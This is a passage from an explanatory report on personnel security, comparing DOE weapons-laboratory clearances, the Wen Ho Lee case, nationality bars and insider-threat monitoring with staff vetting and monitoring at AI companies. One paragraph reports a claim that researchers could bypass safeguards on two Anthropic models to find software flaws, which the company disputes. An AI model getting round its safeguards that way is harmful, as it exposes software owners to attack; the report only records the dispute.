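| Pressure to answer | Refusing can cost the clearance; a knowing lie is a felony | Refusing can cost the job; a lie can lead to dismissal | As for any private employer |
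| Who decides | DOE officials, then a DOE judge if the person contests it | The company | The company |
| Doubt | Counts against the person | The company's own judgement, within employment law | Criteria in the separate SenL framework |
| Reasons | A detailed letter, except for classified matter | A copy of any background report that counts against the person; otherwise usually none | The same legal minimum |
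| Appeal | A hearing, then a three-member panel | A dispute with the reporting firm, or a lawsuit | No outside appeal in the standard |
| Portability | Other agencies generally accept it | None | Each company assigns its own levels |

Vetting results do not transfer between AI companies, so one company cannot easily learn from another's hiring mistakes. Former employers often confirm little more than a person's dates of employment because they fear a defamation suit, so the next company may never hear why someone was dismissed.

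### What the law lets an employer find out

A commercial screening firm searches court records, buys credit files, and calls universities and past employers. It has no access to intelligence files and can search the FBI's criminal database only if a statute allows it. If an applicant met a foreign intelligence officer in Dubai last year, the meeting may appear in a government file but not in any record that an AI company can buy.

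Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a company must tell an applicant in writing before buying a background report and get written permission. If it intends to reject the applicant because of the report, it must first supply a copy so that the applicant can dispute errors. Federal agencies may skip that last step when warning the applicant would endanger a national security investigation, but private employers have no such exemption when they screen applicants.

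California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, also has the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), which covers reports by outside firms on a person's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must explain the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the applicant's permission and offer the applicant a copy of the report, whether or not it leads to a rejection. An employer that breaks these rules can owe the applicant $10,000 even if the applicant lost nothing.

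Security specialists say this makes a proper check for foreign influence impossible. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, who told the Senate Judiciary Committee that job applicants should not get to see what a counterintelligence check found about them. If a spy applied for a job and the screening firm discovered that their last employer shared an address with a front company for a foreign ministry, the copy would show which detail exposed them, and the foreign intelligence service could correct it before sending another spy.

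But the applicant may only have rented a desk in the same building. California's legislature passed the act in 1975 because private investigators were compiling files on people's characters that could lose them a job or a home, and those people often had no chance to correct the files. Mistakes are especially likely in checks for foreign ties, because thousands of people can share one English spelling of a Chinese or Arabic name. Without a copy of the report, an innocent applicant would learn only that the company had chosen someone else.

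The act is also less of an obstacle than Lyons's testimony suggests, because its notice and copy requirements do not apply when an employer commissions a report on someone it already suspects of wrongdoing. If an engineer begins downloading files at night, the company can have him investigated without warning him. It can also use its own staff, in which case it must hand over certain public records it collects, such as convictions and lawsuits, but not an analyst's opinion. The notice and copy requirements mainly affect routine checks on applicants by outside specialists. Smaller companies need these specialists most because they cannot afford their own investigators.

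DOE can also keep a source secret, but its certification and hearing rules limit the harm to the clearance holder. If California exempted AI companies from the act, the companies could keep the evidence secret without those safeguards. Just Security suggests that Congress override only the procedural requirements, and only for defined sensitive jobs, but a wrongly suspected applicant would still have nobody to complain to.

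Other laws restrict what a company may ask. Just Security proposes that companies adapt the government's Adjudicative Guidelines for the few people who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards. The guidelines on foreign influence and the handling of protected information would transfer fairly easily. The guideline on finances would too, because California's restrictions on credit checks for job applicants exempt positions with access to trade secrets.

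The guidelines on crime, alcohol and psychological conditions would be much harder to copy. In California, employers generally may not ask about an arrest that did not lead to a conviction, whereas DOE can revoke a clearance over one. Employers there must usually make a conditional offer before asking about convictions, and background-check firms normally may not report convictions more than seven years old. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, employers cannot ask about mental illness or treatment for alcoholism before making an offer, and later questions must meet strict conditions. Most private employers also cannot require a polygraph, and discrimination law generally prevents them from rejecting people because of their national origin.

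Since 2023, California's general privacy law has let applicants and employees ask to see the personal information that a large company holds about them, subject to exceptions. California also voids nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor, which conflicts with the restrictions that the SL5 draft would place on departing custodians. A company can hold a former custodian to confidentiality, but it cannot bar her from working for a rival for two years while her knowledge goes out of date.

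### Help from the government

Specialists broadly agree that companies need some government help with vetting. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, lists vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities among the tasks on which companies and governments should work together. Participants did not rate it among the ten most important areas.

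The US government offered that help on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum told the Pentagon, DOE, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, testing defences and "assisting with personnel vetting". *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, by the law firm Crowell, describes the arrangement as voluntary.

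The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026. The White House did not require them to announce the partnerships or explain what help with vetting would involve, so a company could be receiving that help without the public or its job applicants knowing. The memorandum does not override California law or give the agencies new power to investigate private citizens.

The lightest form of government help would be advice. Nevo proposed in 2025 that DCSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, design a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. Just Security goes further and suggests that the government keep any sensitive intelligence to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. The company would then have nothing to disclose under ICRAA beyond its own checks. In the SL5 Task Force's government route, the most complete option, officials would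 investigate and judge the staff using their existing procedures.

A recommendation without reasons would bring back a problem the Supreme Court addressed in 1959. William Greene, an engineer and senior manager at a private aircraft company, lost his job after the Navy withdrew his clearance based on statements by people he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy*, the court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized such a procedure. The government responded by creating hearings for contractors' employees. The Department of Defense still reviews their cases this way, asking whether a clearance is "clearly consistent with the national interest". An AI engineer whose employer turned her down on official advice would have no clearance decision to contest, and the White House has stated that its memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court.

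A company might have its own reasons to hesitate before giving the government its employees' personal histories. In the same memorandum, the White House told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models would be giving those histories to the other side.

The nuclear power industry offers a precedent that gives workers more protection, and Nevo cites its regulator's rules as a model for exceptions to employment law. Private companies run most US nuclear power stations and decide who may enter the sensitive areas unescorted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells them what to check, including employment history, credit, psychological fitness and FBI criminal records obtained from fingerprints. A worker the company rejects must get the reasons and an impartial review. Congress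 passed a statute to give these companies access to FBI records, and an equivalent scheme for AI would almost certainly need a statute too.

Companies can already use classified contracts to get some of their staff vetted. Before a company can do classified work on its own premises, it needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that the company can be trusted with classified information. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for a contract that requires access to such information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines the company's ownership, including foreign investors, and its senior managers must obtain personal clearances. The company must also appoint a senior official to run an insider threat program.

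Once it has the facility clearance, the company can nominate employees for the full government investigation, but only those who need classified information for their work. RAND describes this need and sponsorship by a government agency as conditions of any clearance. A company may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. If 300 people can access its model weights and 40 of them work on a classified Pentagon contract, it can normally clear only those 40. The other 260 would have to join the classified work first.

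Requiring clearances for everyone would also exclude most of the foreign researchers AI companies depend on, because clearances are normally limited to citizens. A company that demanded one for a job with no classified work could face a discrimination claim. Even for the 40, the company learns only whether the government granted the clearance and does not see the investigation file. A clearance means the government has judged an employee fit to protect its secrets, which is useful evidence about his character but does not show whether he would take a training method to a competitor.

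A few clearances could still be valuable if they went to the right people. Nevo recommends clearing key staff at AI companies faster so that intelligence agencies can warn them about specific threats. A cleared head of security could hear that a foreign service was trying to place someone on a particular team, although she might not be able to tell the team's hiring managers. Companies that already do classified work have found such sharing slow. At a March 2026 meeting of the committee that advises on industrial security, a representative of cleared contractors complained that clearance decisions were taking longer and asked what had become of a policy on sharing insider threat information (NISPPAC, 2026).

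## Nationality and foreign ties

A Q clearance requires US citizenship, but adjudicators also consider foreign ties. Suppose a Livermore chemist was born in Shanghai, became an American citizen in her twenties and still phones her parents there every Sunday. Her parents raise a concern under Guideline B, which covers foreign influence. The concern is greater than it would be if they lived in Toronto, because China's government has a long record of spying on the United States. She can address the concern by showing that she reported her foreign contacts promptly, or that her loyalties in the United States are strong enough that she would resolve any conflict in its favour.

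Guideline C, on foreign preference, does not disqualify someone merely for holding a second citizenship, though hiding one is a problem. Both guidelines therefore require adjudicators to assess each person individually. Congress has taken a blunter approach to foreign scientists who do unclassified work at the weapons laboratories.

### The 2025 bar on four nationalities

In December 2024 Congress barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, starting on 15 April 2025. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, also covers weapons factories and sites that support naval reactors. US citizens are exempt, even if they hold a second passport from one of the four countries. Green-card holders, international nuclear inspectors and people exchanging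 information on nonproliferation under international agreements are also exempt. The nonproliferation exemption partly addresses an objection from the Biden administration. AIP reported that the administration had warned that an earlier version would cut US officials off from Chinese and Russian experts.

The Secretary of Energy can waive the bar for an individual, but must certify four things to Congress at least 30 days before admitting them:

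- Admitting the person serves national security.
- The person will see no classified information.
- DOE has consulted other agencies about reducing the risks.
- A background review found no unreported link to the other country's military or intelligence services.

The statute applies only to facilities that directly support the weapons mission. Ambrose's *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (2024) reports that Congress's explanatory statement said officials could partition mixed-use facilities such as the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser. The Department of Energy (DOE) *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026) goes further, extending the bar to "any facility" of the three laboratories outside the public areas. It also prohibits nationals of a longer list of sensitive countries from directly supervising a cleared contractor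 employee without a DOE waiver.

In February 2025 the director of Los Alamos, Thom Mason, told a House committee that about 100 citizens of the four countries worked there and that the number was falling. *DOE National Labs Describe Impacts from Trump Orders* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Livermore's director counted about 60 Chinese citizens without green cards. Los Alamos then withdrew site and computer access it had already approved for citizens of the four countries. Its *Communication to the LANSCE User Community*, a notice to outside scientists who use its neutron facility, said that research teams could still include such people, but only if they neither visited nor logged in. These figures do not show how many people lost their work and how many obtained a waiver or a green card.

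None of these people had access to classified information, which Mason said the laboratories deny to all foreign nationals. The ban can therefore add protection only for information that a foreign scientist might learn from unclassified work, overhear, or persuade a cleared colleague to hand over. Mason said that past espionage at Los Alamos had generally involved classified information. The ban also would not have affected the man at the centre of the laboratory's most notorious investigation, who was a US citizen.

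### Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee was born in Taiwan in 1939 and worked at Los Alamos from the late 1970s on the computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. The FBI first noticed him in 1982, when agents listening to a scientist suspected of spying for China heard Lee offer to help the man. In 1994 the government received credible information that Lee had helped Chinese scientists with codes and software. Nobody examined his computer either time.

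An examination after 1993 would have found mishandled weapons files. Between 1993 and 1997, Lee gathered secret and confidential weapons files, moved them to an unclassified network that outsiders could reach from the internet, and copied them to portable tapes. The files totaled more than 800 megabytes, or over 400,000 pages, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). The committee found that Lee had no authority to make the copies and had repeatedly lied to investigators. Lee later said he had thrown the missing tapes away, and the FBI searched a landfill without finding them.

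In 1995 DOE concluded that China had obtained secret information about the W-88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles, and opened an inquiry to find the source. In a June 1995 plan, an investigator proposed starting with US citizens "of Chinese heritage" who had worked on the design. The investigators instead collected the names of people who had access to W-88 information, had travelled to China or had hosted Chinese visitors. Lee was on the lists, and colleagues and FBI contacts kept mentioning him because of the earlier suspicions.

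Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, later reviewed the case for the attorney general. *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, a chapter of his review, describes how a broad list of suspects shrank to one couple. A panel of weapons designers had established only a limited leak, but DOE overstated it to the FBI, and this hid other places where the leak could have occurred. An early draft of DOE's report warned that investigators had excluded nobody and still had records to check. DOE staff cut the warning about further checks, removed another person from the list of suspects for no documented reason, and named Lee and his wife Sylvia "the most logical suspects". The FBI received the report on 28 May 1996, opened a full investigation of the Lees two days later, and investigated nobody else. An FBI supervisor who read the report later called it "a piece of junk" and said there could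 easily be three hundred suspects.

The FBI did not watch Lee, its only suspect in the espionage investigation. It first asked DOE to leave his access alone so that he would not realize he was under investigation. In August 1997 the FBI's director told DOE to stop treating the investigation as a reason to keep him in place, but DOE left him there for another 16 months. During that time he could enter a vault of 50,000 classified documents. Bellows concluded in his summary for the Justice Department that agents could have searched Lee's computer files at any point from 1996 to 1998, but poor legal advice and bad communication stopped them. Lee made one of his most serious downloads in 1997, while he was under investigation.

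In December 1998 a DOE contractor gave Lee a polygraph test and wrongly reported that he had passed, and the FBI nearly dropped the case. On 5 March 1999 Lee agreed to a search of his office, which led to the evidence of copying. Two days later FBI agents interrogated him and made threatening references to electrocution. Los Alamos fired him the next day, and the press named him.

Prosecutors charged Lee on 10 December 1999 with 59 counts of mishandling classified nuclear weapons data, but not with spying. At the bail hearing a senior Los Alamos official testified that the codes could, in the wrong hands, "change the global strategic balance". Judge James Parker refused bail, and Lee went into solitary confinement, where guards manacled him. The case weakened the following summer, when an FBI agent admitted that some of his testimony had been wrong and other weapons scientists disputed the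 value of the codes. On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information. Parker sentenced him to 278 days, about the time he had already served.

Parker told Lee that the executive branch had misled the court about the detention, and apologized for the "unfair manner" in which it had held him, according to ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*. The attorney general and the FBI director told Congress that they would probably have won at trial and had settled partly to avoid exposing secrets, Democracy Now! reported. Bellows found that the hunt had wasted "years investigating the wrong crime", as quoted by FAS (2001). By then the FBI had shifted its search for the source of the W-88 leak towards the Pentagon and its contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service (2000).

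Robert Vrooman, a former counterintelligence chief at Los Alamos, said investigators had singled Lee out because of his ethnicity. Bellows and the Senate report rejected the accusation. Bellows pointed out that nobody had carried out the June 1995 plan and that the lists included people of many origins. Of 20 Livermore employees named in DOE's report, nine were born in the United States and eight in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong.

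A search for people who have travelled to China or hosted Chinese visitors will pick out Chinese Americans more often, even if nobody intends it. DOE had also named other employees with both access and travel to China, and the FBI did not investigate them. Lee's contacts and false statements justified an investigation, but his ancestry may have made it easier for officials to accept a weak case against him alone. The evidence of his real offence was on the laboratory's own computers, and finding it did not depend on where he was born.

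The Wen Ho Lee case hurt recruitment at the laboratories. In 2000 two associations of Asian American academics urged scientists not to apply for jobs there, and The New York Times reported that July that Asian and Asian American scientists were staying away, especially from Los Alamos. A DOE task force on racial profiling had already found distrust among Asian American staff. The size of the loss is uncertain because the evidence is mostly testimony and technology companies were hiring heavily at the time. In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks of personal information.

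### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft linked to China. Prosecutors also used it against academics who had not disclosed Chinese funding or appointments. The department never published a full list of cases, so MIT Technology Review compiled one in December 2021. It counted 77 cases and about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both offences. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, although many of the rest were abroad or still awaiting trial.

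Some of the cases against academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury failed to reach a verdict. Four months later, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after DOE officials indicated that he had not been required to disclose the ties in question. The most successful cases usually involved a provable lie. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, was convicted of making false statements about a Chinese recruitment programme. Turab Lookman, a scientist at Los Alamos, pleaded guilty in 2020 to lying to a counterintelligence officer about the same programme and received five years' probation.

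The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led the department's national security division, said he had found no sign of prejudice in the decisions to prosecute, but that grouping the cases under China's name had contributed to a harmful perception of bias.

Yu Xie, a Princeton sociologist, and colleagues measured that harm in *Caught in the Crossfire* (PNAS, 2023). Between December 2021 and March 2022 they surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent who held tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

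Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer the survey, and many people who think about leaving never do. The respondents also worked at universities, under different rules from company engineers. Their answers still matter for the design of vetting systems, which depend on staff volunteering information. A researcher who expects his employer or the FBI to treat him as a suspect has good reason not to report that a stranger at a conference offered him money.

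### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In early June 2026, the White House offered AI companies help with vetting in its memorandum NSPM-11. A week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

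The department was concerned about the models' abilities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a US company told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic answered that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. No one publicly accused any of Anthropic's staff.

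On 26 June Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, expressly including "deemed export". Foreign staff therefore lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days.

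This order was broader than the weapons laboratories' bar because it required a licence for Canadian engineers as well as Chinese ones. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for extending it to every foreign person. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. According to reporting cited by Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of AI companies from the most advanced models, but left the idea out of a June executive order after the industry objected.

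### Deemed exports and technology control plans

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The person's country is that of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. An engineer with a US green card does not count as a foreign person.

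It is uncertain how far the rule reaches inside an AI company. An employee who can copy the weights has probably received the technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. An employee who types questions into a model sees neither its weights nor its source code, and Commerce has long treated the use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In 2025, Commerce abandoned a rule that would have put weights on its control list.

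The model's answers raise a separate export control problem. Suppose a French biologist at an AI company runs a safety test to see whether an unreleased model will explain how to make a controlled toxin. If the answer is accurate and detailed enough, the company may have exported controlled technology to France.

Chip makers and aerospace firms manage such risks with a technology control plan, which sets out written procedures for who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. Commerce Department guidance lists six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. An AI company would first identify which jobs involve controlled information and then check the nationality and foreign ties of the people in them. Just Security recommends that companies log employees' prompts to internal models and the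 models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a stored file.

If a job does require a licence, the company must apply separately for each foreign employee, submit a résumé, and keep the employee away from the controlled work while it waits. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The State Department's separate rules for military technology are stricter, and its policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A company might therefore have to keep its Chinese staff off certain weapons-related tests, though not off its models altogether.

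Companies generally cannot restrict hiring to US citizens, because federal law forbids employers to reject green-card holders, refugees and people granted asylum over their citizenship status unless a law or government contract requires it. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023, alleging that it refused to hire refugees and people granted asylum, but later dropped the case.

### Whether to judge the passport or the person

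The companies would lose a great deal if they could not employ foreigners. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a finding by MacroPolo, which tracks who publishes at leading AI conferences, that 38% took their first degree in China. Both figures overstate how many people a nationality rule would exclude, since many of these researchers have become citizens or obtained green cards. The figures also include academics, and the AI companies do not publish their own numbers.

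Those who favour strict limits cite Chinese law. At a February 2025 hearing of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, Senator Mike Lee said that China can compel its citizens to disclose whatever would serve its strategic goals. On this view, a clean record offers little reassurance, because Beijing could force an honest researcher to become a source. Paul Dabbar, who oversaw DOE's science laboratories in the first Trump administration, told the committee that he had found laboratory staff who were also legally working for China. He wanted to make exclusion the default and grant waivers, because the power to approve visitors tends to pass down to the laboratories themselves. Senator Tom Cotton objected that about 8,000 of the 40,000 foreign scientists at DOE's laboratories were Chinese or Russian, while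 American scientists had no such access in China or Russia.

Anna Puglisi, formerly the US government's national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, agreed that the pressure on Chinese scientists is real. But she told the senators that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only help China, and that the government must protect the rights of people of Chinese ethnicity. Just Security argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct rather than their nationality. It cites a State Department rule that does not exclude employees of approved foreign companies from US military technology on the basis of nationality alone. The company can screen employees for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, business ties and other signs that they might pass the technology on. Just Security recommends that AI companies do the same, and warns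 that China is recruiting the researchers American companies turn away.

The danger of coercion is the best reason for strict limits, but citizenship is a poor measure of that danger. Governments pressure people through their parents and property, which remain within reach after a change of citizenship. The weapons laboratories' bar excludes a Chinese physicist with no family left in China but admits a naturalized chemist who calls family in Shanghai every Sunday. It would not exclude a Saudi citizen, such as the engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI. Guideline B, the foreign influence standard for security clearances, deals with the chemist's situation much better.

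An AI company that vets employees by their foreign contacts cannot see most of those contacts without intelligence files, and an employee under pressure has good reason to hide that pressure. A nationality rule is easy to apply and hard to evade by lying about one's friends, so companies may still be tempted to use it for the few jobs with direct access to model weights. For most other jobs, it would exclude many honest people to stop a few spies, who could come from a country not on the list or already hold a US passport.

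Foreign employees also risk more by criticizing their employer. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual work visa for engineers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. If their access to the company's models also depends on a government licence, reporting a safety problem to a regulator could put both their career and their residence at risk.

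## Watching staff after they are hired

Background checks and continuous vetting are unlikely to reveal a secret payment from a foreign intelligence service, so organizations also monitor what staff do at work, including which files they open, what they copy and when they enter the building. The weapons laboratories do this under published government standards, while AI companies write their own rules and publish almost none of them.

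### The 2011 order and its 26 standards

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents from networks she was allowed to use and gave them to WikiLeaks. Investigators identified her only after she described the leak to a stranger online, who reported her.

President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which requires agencies to run a program that detects and prevents insider threats and to appoint a senior official to oversee the protection of classified information. The order also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, co-led by the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence. In November 2012 the task force issued 26 minimum standards in six groups: the senior official's duties, the program's own staff, central analysis, access to records, monitoring of networks, and training for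 everyone with a clearance. An agency reaches "full operating capability" when it meets all 26, according to *Nuclear Security* (2023), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of DOE's program.

The task force defined an insider threat as the chance that someone will use authorized access to harm the security of the United States, "wittingly or unwittingly". The harm can come from espionage, terrorism, unauthorized disclosure of classified information, or the loss or degradation of government resources. The definition covers careless engineers as well as spies, but only when the harm is to national security.

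The most intrusive standard requires user activity monitoring on all classified networks. A government directive defines this as the ability to observe and record a person's actions "at any time, on any device accessing U.S. Government information". The records can include keystrokes, screenshots, copies of files, and the contents of emails and chats. Cleared staff sign an agreement accepting the monitoring, and a banner reminds them of it when they log in.

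### From log entry to referral

An engineer at Los Alamos who normally copies about ten design files a month might copy 400 from a classified system to a disc at 11 one night. The increase would cause the monitoring software to alert DOE's Analysis and Referral Center, the central team that handles insider threat information for the whole department.

An analyst there looks for an explanation in other records, which can come from security, counterintelligence, human resources, computer security and law enforcement. If the engineer's supervisor had asked him to prepare for a design review at Livermore the next morning, the analyst can close the matter. The analyst might instead find an unreported trip abroad, a resignation letter, or a grievance against his manager, which investigators often treat as a warning sign.

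If the analyst cannot explain the copying, the center refers the case. A case with signs of spying would go to counterintelligence investigators, and federal law requires an agency to tell the FBI immediately if classified information may have reached a foreign power. Other cases go to the local insider threat working group at Los Alamos, which includes counterintelligence, physical security, computer security and personnel security staff. The personnel security staff can open a review of the engineer's clearance. Under its 2016 procedures, the center should tell the senior official about the referral, and whoever handles the case should report the result in writing to the center's director.

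The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Energy's Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (2023), based on an inspection from May 2021 to June 2022, found that DOE did not reliably follow these steps. Local groups did not consistently send the center information. The center's director said one reason was that contractors feared losing their contracts, since a private company that runs a laboratory must report its own employees to DOE, which pays it. Some groups analyzed the information themselves, although that was supposed to be the center's job.

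The center also had trouble learning what happened to its referrals. Inspectors found four for which it had received no update. An analyst said he was checking on open cases, but staff often did this by phone or email without keeping a record. The DOE Office of Inspector General withheld the total number of referrals, so readers cannot tell whether four was a large share.

The senior official responsible for the whole program had no access to the referrals. He told inspectors that he lacked the clearance to enter the intelligence office's areas and had no classified account. Intelligence staff said he could have had an account but never asked for one. He relied on the center's deputy director to tell him about the most severe cases. The engineer's copying could therefore have become a dispute between Los Alamos and the center without his knowledge.

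### Seven standards unmet after eight years

DOE started its insider threat program in June 2014. GAO examined how the program worked at the three laboratories and five other weapons sites, and reported in May 2023 that DOE still had not met seven of the 26 standards.

| Standard | What was missing at DOE |
|---|---|
| Train cleared employees within 30 days and every year after that | DOE's order did not require annual training, and practice varied by site |
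| Verify that they completed the training | Many contractors kept their own records, so DOE could not fully check |
| Review the program's compliance with law, privacy and civil liberties | DOE had no formal process for independent reviews |
| Monitor user activity on all classified networks | Coverage was incomplete |
| Set procedures for obtaining sensitive records | Program staff had no set way to request files such as those held by law enforcement |
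| Train program staff in privacy and civil liberties law | Training was informal and varied by site |
| Report to the Secretary of Energy every year | The last report covered 2017 |

The monitoring gap was the most serious for security. DOE officials did not know how many stand-alone classified networks the department had, so they could not tell how much activity they were missing. They told auditors they could still respond to a problem on an unmonitored network if something else drew attention to it, but this would not help against a spy who copied files there without raising suspicion.

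Two of the other missing standards protect staff from the program. One requires the people who read employees' records to know the privacy laws, and the other requires someone to check that they obey them. The chair of one local group reported giving briefings on civil liberties twice a year, while another chair said the site had offered nothing beyond what headquarters supplied. DOE had set written limits on its monitoring but had no regular way to check whether program staff followed them.

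Outside reviewers had been pointing out such problems since 2015. GAO counted 45 key findings and recommendations from Carnegie Mellon University, NASA, the national task force and DOE's own assessment office. NASA, which DOE had brought in for its experience evaluating programs, found that 16 of the 18 problems it had identified in 2015 remained unresolved in September 2021. It then withdrew from an agreement to help DOE until 2025. DOE officials had told NASA's reviewers that DOE did not need more documentation because staff already knew what to do, and that more documentation might bring more accountability. DOE had completed only 10 of the 55 tasks in its strategic plan when it stopped tracking them in 2019.

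GAO blamed much of the delay on a split between two offices. The senior official worked in DOE's security office, but the intelligence and counterintelligence office ran and funded the Analysis and Referral Center. The center stored its cases in a counterintelligence database, and officials there argued that the insider threat program should not receive investigative files. They had some reason to be careful, since a suspected spy who learns of an investigation can destroy evidence. But the senior official overseeing the program could not judge whether it worked without knowing about its cases. The Director of National Intelligence recommended a separate office, but in February 2023 the Secretary kept the senior official in the security office and moved the position up one level.

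The laboratories' contracts made coordination harder. DOE's 2014 order required contractors to give the program data but did not specify which data to send, when or to whom, and Sandia's contract did not include the order. Staff in one local group called the work an "unfunded mandate" because the groups had no dedicated money and relied on existing security and counterintelligence budgets. Some of the groups' chairs wanted more money, while others said they generally had enough.

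DOE's program office received about $3 million a year from 2018 to 2022 and spent half of it on contractor support. DOE and its contractors employed more than 133,000 people. The center had a separate budget, which DOE does not disclose. An official there estimated that, to monitor the classified networks properly and extend coverage to all unclassified ones, it needed another $50 million for software and hardware, plus $5 million to hire 20 analysts over five years.

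The monitoring contractor quoted three five-year prices for software, hardware and staff, from about $40 million for 20,000 users to $68 million for 100,000. These work out to about $400 and $136 per user per year, much less than the $5,000 or more that a Top Secret-level investigation costs. But money alone would not have fixed the program. One group of reviewers told GAO that DOE did not know what it needed and would not know how to allocate extra funds.

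In 2017 DOE reported about 250 unclassified incidents related to insider threats and considered about 100 of them serious. Most of the incidents it recorded involved mistakes, such as sending classified information over unclassified systems or leaving secure areas unattended. The few malicious cases included a man who took nearly $500,000 in bribes and went to prison for 18 months. A program like DOE's probably prevents more harm by catching mistakes early than by catching spies.

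### What DOE has fixed

DOE accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations. By May 2026 GAO had closed five as implemented and rated the other two partially addressed. DOE resumed its annual reports, starting with 2022. In December 2024 it issued a new order, 470.5A, which moved the Analysis and Referral Center into the insider threat program and made it answer to the senior official. The order gives local working groups 14 specific responsibilities in place of four vague ones and sets out what contractors must report.

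Two GAO recommendations are still open. The first is to track what outside reviewers recommend. DOE has promised a tool for this, and GAO is waiting to see it work. The second is to assess the staff, money and technology the program needs and recommend to the Secretary how to allocate them.

GAO closed four of the five recommendations mainly because of the wording of the new order. The closures show that DOE has assigned responsibilities more clearly, but not that an alert from Los Alamos now reaches the right person. GAO has not published a new count of unmet standards. In 2023, DOE officials planned to extend monitoring to all unclassified networks by 2027, which would cover much of the ordinary email and web use at the laboratories.

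### How AI companies watch their staff

AI companies monitor staff with commercial software that any large bank might buy. Data-loss prevention software inspects data leaving by email, web upload or USB drive, and can block it. Behaviour analytics software learns each employee's usual pattern of activity and flags anything unusual, such as a researcher suddenly opening hundreds of documents from another team. A log management system collects records from laptops, cloud services and door badges so that an investigator can search them in one place.

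The companies' job advertisements show how they use these tools. An Anthropic "internal risk" investigator handles technical alerts, runs inquiries from start to finish, conducts "sensitive interviews" with staff and looks for outsiders who may be trying to recruit or pressure employees, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article about the hiring. A copy of one advertisement on the jobs site refresh.cv asks for at least eight years' experience in insider risk or corporate investigations and five in investigative interviewing. The investigator will also help write the indicators used to flag risky behaviour by employees.

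At OpenAI, a senior global security investigator works on cases that can last for months, using logs, device forensics, access records, public sources and interviews. Huxiu reports that the job requires eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and pays a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024, OpenAI advertised for a less senior insider risk investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000.

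The OpenAI investigator works with human resources, legal and computer security staff, much as an analyst at DOE's center would. This cooperation should be easier at an AI company than it was at DOE, since the staff all answer to the same chief executive and none works for a contractor worried about its contract.

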